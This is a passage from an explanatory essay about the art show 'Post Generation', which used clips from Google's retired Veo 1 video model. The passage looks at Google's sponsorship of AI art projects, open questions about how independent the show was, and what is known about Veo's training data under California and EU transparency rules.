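| "Post Generation" | Not reported | Probably Tarighian | Garbled text, hidden labour, moving bodies | Clips from the retired Veo 1 |

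The artist Refik Anadol and Efsun Erkılıç founded Dataland, a museum of AI art in Los Angeles that opened on 20 June 2026. In *Powering the world’s first AI arts museum*, Lane, a Google vice president, writes that the company's cloud service helps run everything from the ticketing to the pixels on the walls. Punto Informatico's *Google apre il primo museo di arte AI al mondo* describes a museum powered by Google's own models and data centres as marketing. That seems a fair description of Google's interest, though the headline goes too far in crediting Google with opening the museum.

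Dataland (2025) announced an open call for the residency the previous October. More than 500 artists applied, and fewer than one in a hundred got a place. The museum and Anadol's studio screened the applications, Dataland (2026) reports, and the jury then included curators from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and London's Serpentine Galleries. Google's three jurors couldn't outvote the other four, which is a safeguard. Nobody has described anything similar for "Post Generation", but small shows organised by one person rarely have a jury, even outside Google.

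One work in "Plus Ultra", the residents' exhibition that opened on 2 December, is quite critical of AI. Google's *4 artists debut works from our first Dataland residency* describes a video installation by Lucia Rebolino about forecasting models that learn from past weather and sometimes smooth extremes towards the average. Rebolino had already made a work about AI climate models that overlook hurricanes and heatwaves, according to the digital art magazine Right Click Save, so the jury knew she made this kind of work. Google DeepMind also makes AI weather models, but Google's description of the installation doesn't mention them.

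"Gradient Canvas" has a physical installation at a Google office in Mountain View. The artists used Google's tools to explore AI as a bridge between people, machines and nature, according to Google's *Gradient Canvas*. But one of them was Trevor Paglen, known for work about surveillance and the biased labels in AI training data. Another, Clement Valla, explores the glitches and errors that arise when people and algorithms make images together, according to Google Arts & Culture's *How Does Technology Change The Way We See Nature?*.

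The Berlin residency focused less on error. According to LAS Art Foundation's *LAS Online Artist Residency* (2026), Google gave Xin Liu and Eunjo Lee access to AI tools and help from engineers for six months. Liu built a simulated world of millions of particles that react only to their neighbours, and Lee made a 20-minute video about human and non-human consciousness. Salway's *Experience two artists’ perspectives on philosophy, science, and AI* (2026) lists Veo among the tools they used.

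In May, SFMOMA, San Francisco's museum of modern art, also used Veo, in a project about Matisse. Christopher Bedford, the museum's director, and Amit Sood, a Google vice president, announced it on Google's blog in *Exploring Matisse's 'Wild Palette'* (2026), and called Veo "advanced" in their introduction. If the worry is that art lends goodwill to a product, a major museum praising a model that people can buy is a far stronger case than three artists at tiat working with one that nobody can use.

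Google has paid for or supported several artists who deal with the limits of AI, so it wouldn't necessarily dislike a show about errors. This weakens one argument for the independence of "Post Generation". The show differs from those artists' projects because its errors came from a named Google product.

### What would settle the question

The first question is who paid for the show. tiat can usually pay artists only when a show has a sponsor. If Google was the sponsor, it had some leverage over the show. If there was no sponsor, the artists may have worked unpaid on a project that reflects well on Google, which is similar to what the Sora testers complained about. A fee from Google with no conditions attached would probably be best for the artists, even though the show would look less independent than if they were unpaid.

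Somebody at Google almost certainly approved the release of the clips, since employees can't normally take internal files to a gallery. That approval is much less intrusive than a right to inspect and reject the finished works, which OpenAI had over its testers' videos. If Google had that right, the artists may have avoided some subjects even if it never rejected anything.

It would also help to know which clips Google held back. A clip that closely resembled a celebrity or a well-known film would be excellent material for a work about how Google trained the model. If the artists never received the clip, they couldn't use it and might not know it existed.

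Finally, the artists' contracts might forbid them to criticise Google, or let Google use their works in its advertising, without visitors knowing. The contracts might also contain no such terms, but neither the artists nor the gallery appears to have published anything about them. Tarighian could clear up most of this with a short notice on the gallery wall saying what Google paid for and whether it saw the works before the opening.

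### Veo's training data

A work about where Veo's training videos came from would have been more awkward for Google than one about extra legs. Google doesn't seem to have said which videos it used for Veo 1. It has said a little about later models. In June 2025 it confirmed to CNBC that it trains AI on YouTube videos, according to PetaPixel's *YouTubers Surprised That Google Uses Their Videos to Train AI Models* (2025), but said it used only a subset and kept to its agreements with creators and media companies. YouTube holds about 20 billion videos, so even 1% would be 200 million.

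TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’* reports that people who post on YouTube can't opt out of having their videos used this way. The reports were about Gemini and Veo 3, so they don't prove that Veo 1 was also trained on YouTube videos, but it very probably was. Google told CNBC that it had "always used YouTube content" to improve its products, and it would have had little reason to leave its own video library out of the training data for its first Veo model.

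A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires developers to publish a description of their training data. It covers generative systems released since the start of 2022, according to CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*, and Google announced Veo 1 within that period. An article on the legal news site Mondaq reports that Google posted documentation on time, that the companies' documents vary in detail, and that the law sets no specific penalty for noncompliance. It is unclear whether Google's documents contain anything useful about Veo 1.

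The European Union has a similar requirement. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, but no equivalent has been found for any Veo model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Google was due to remove the last Veo 1 previews in April 2026, so it may never publish a summary for that model, even if the rules once applied to it.

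Dataland, a Google partner in Los Angeles, promotes its own nature model by saying it was trained only on data that Dataland had permission to use. A visitor to "Post Generation" might reasonably ask whether Google had permission to use all of Veo 1's training data.

Judging by the coverage, none of the three works raises this issue. Tan's came closest to addressing the people in the training videos. She studied generated figures whose movements derive from footage of many real people, most of whom probably don't know that Google may have used it.
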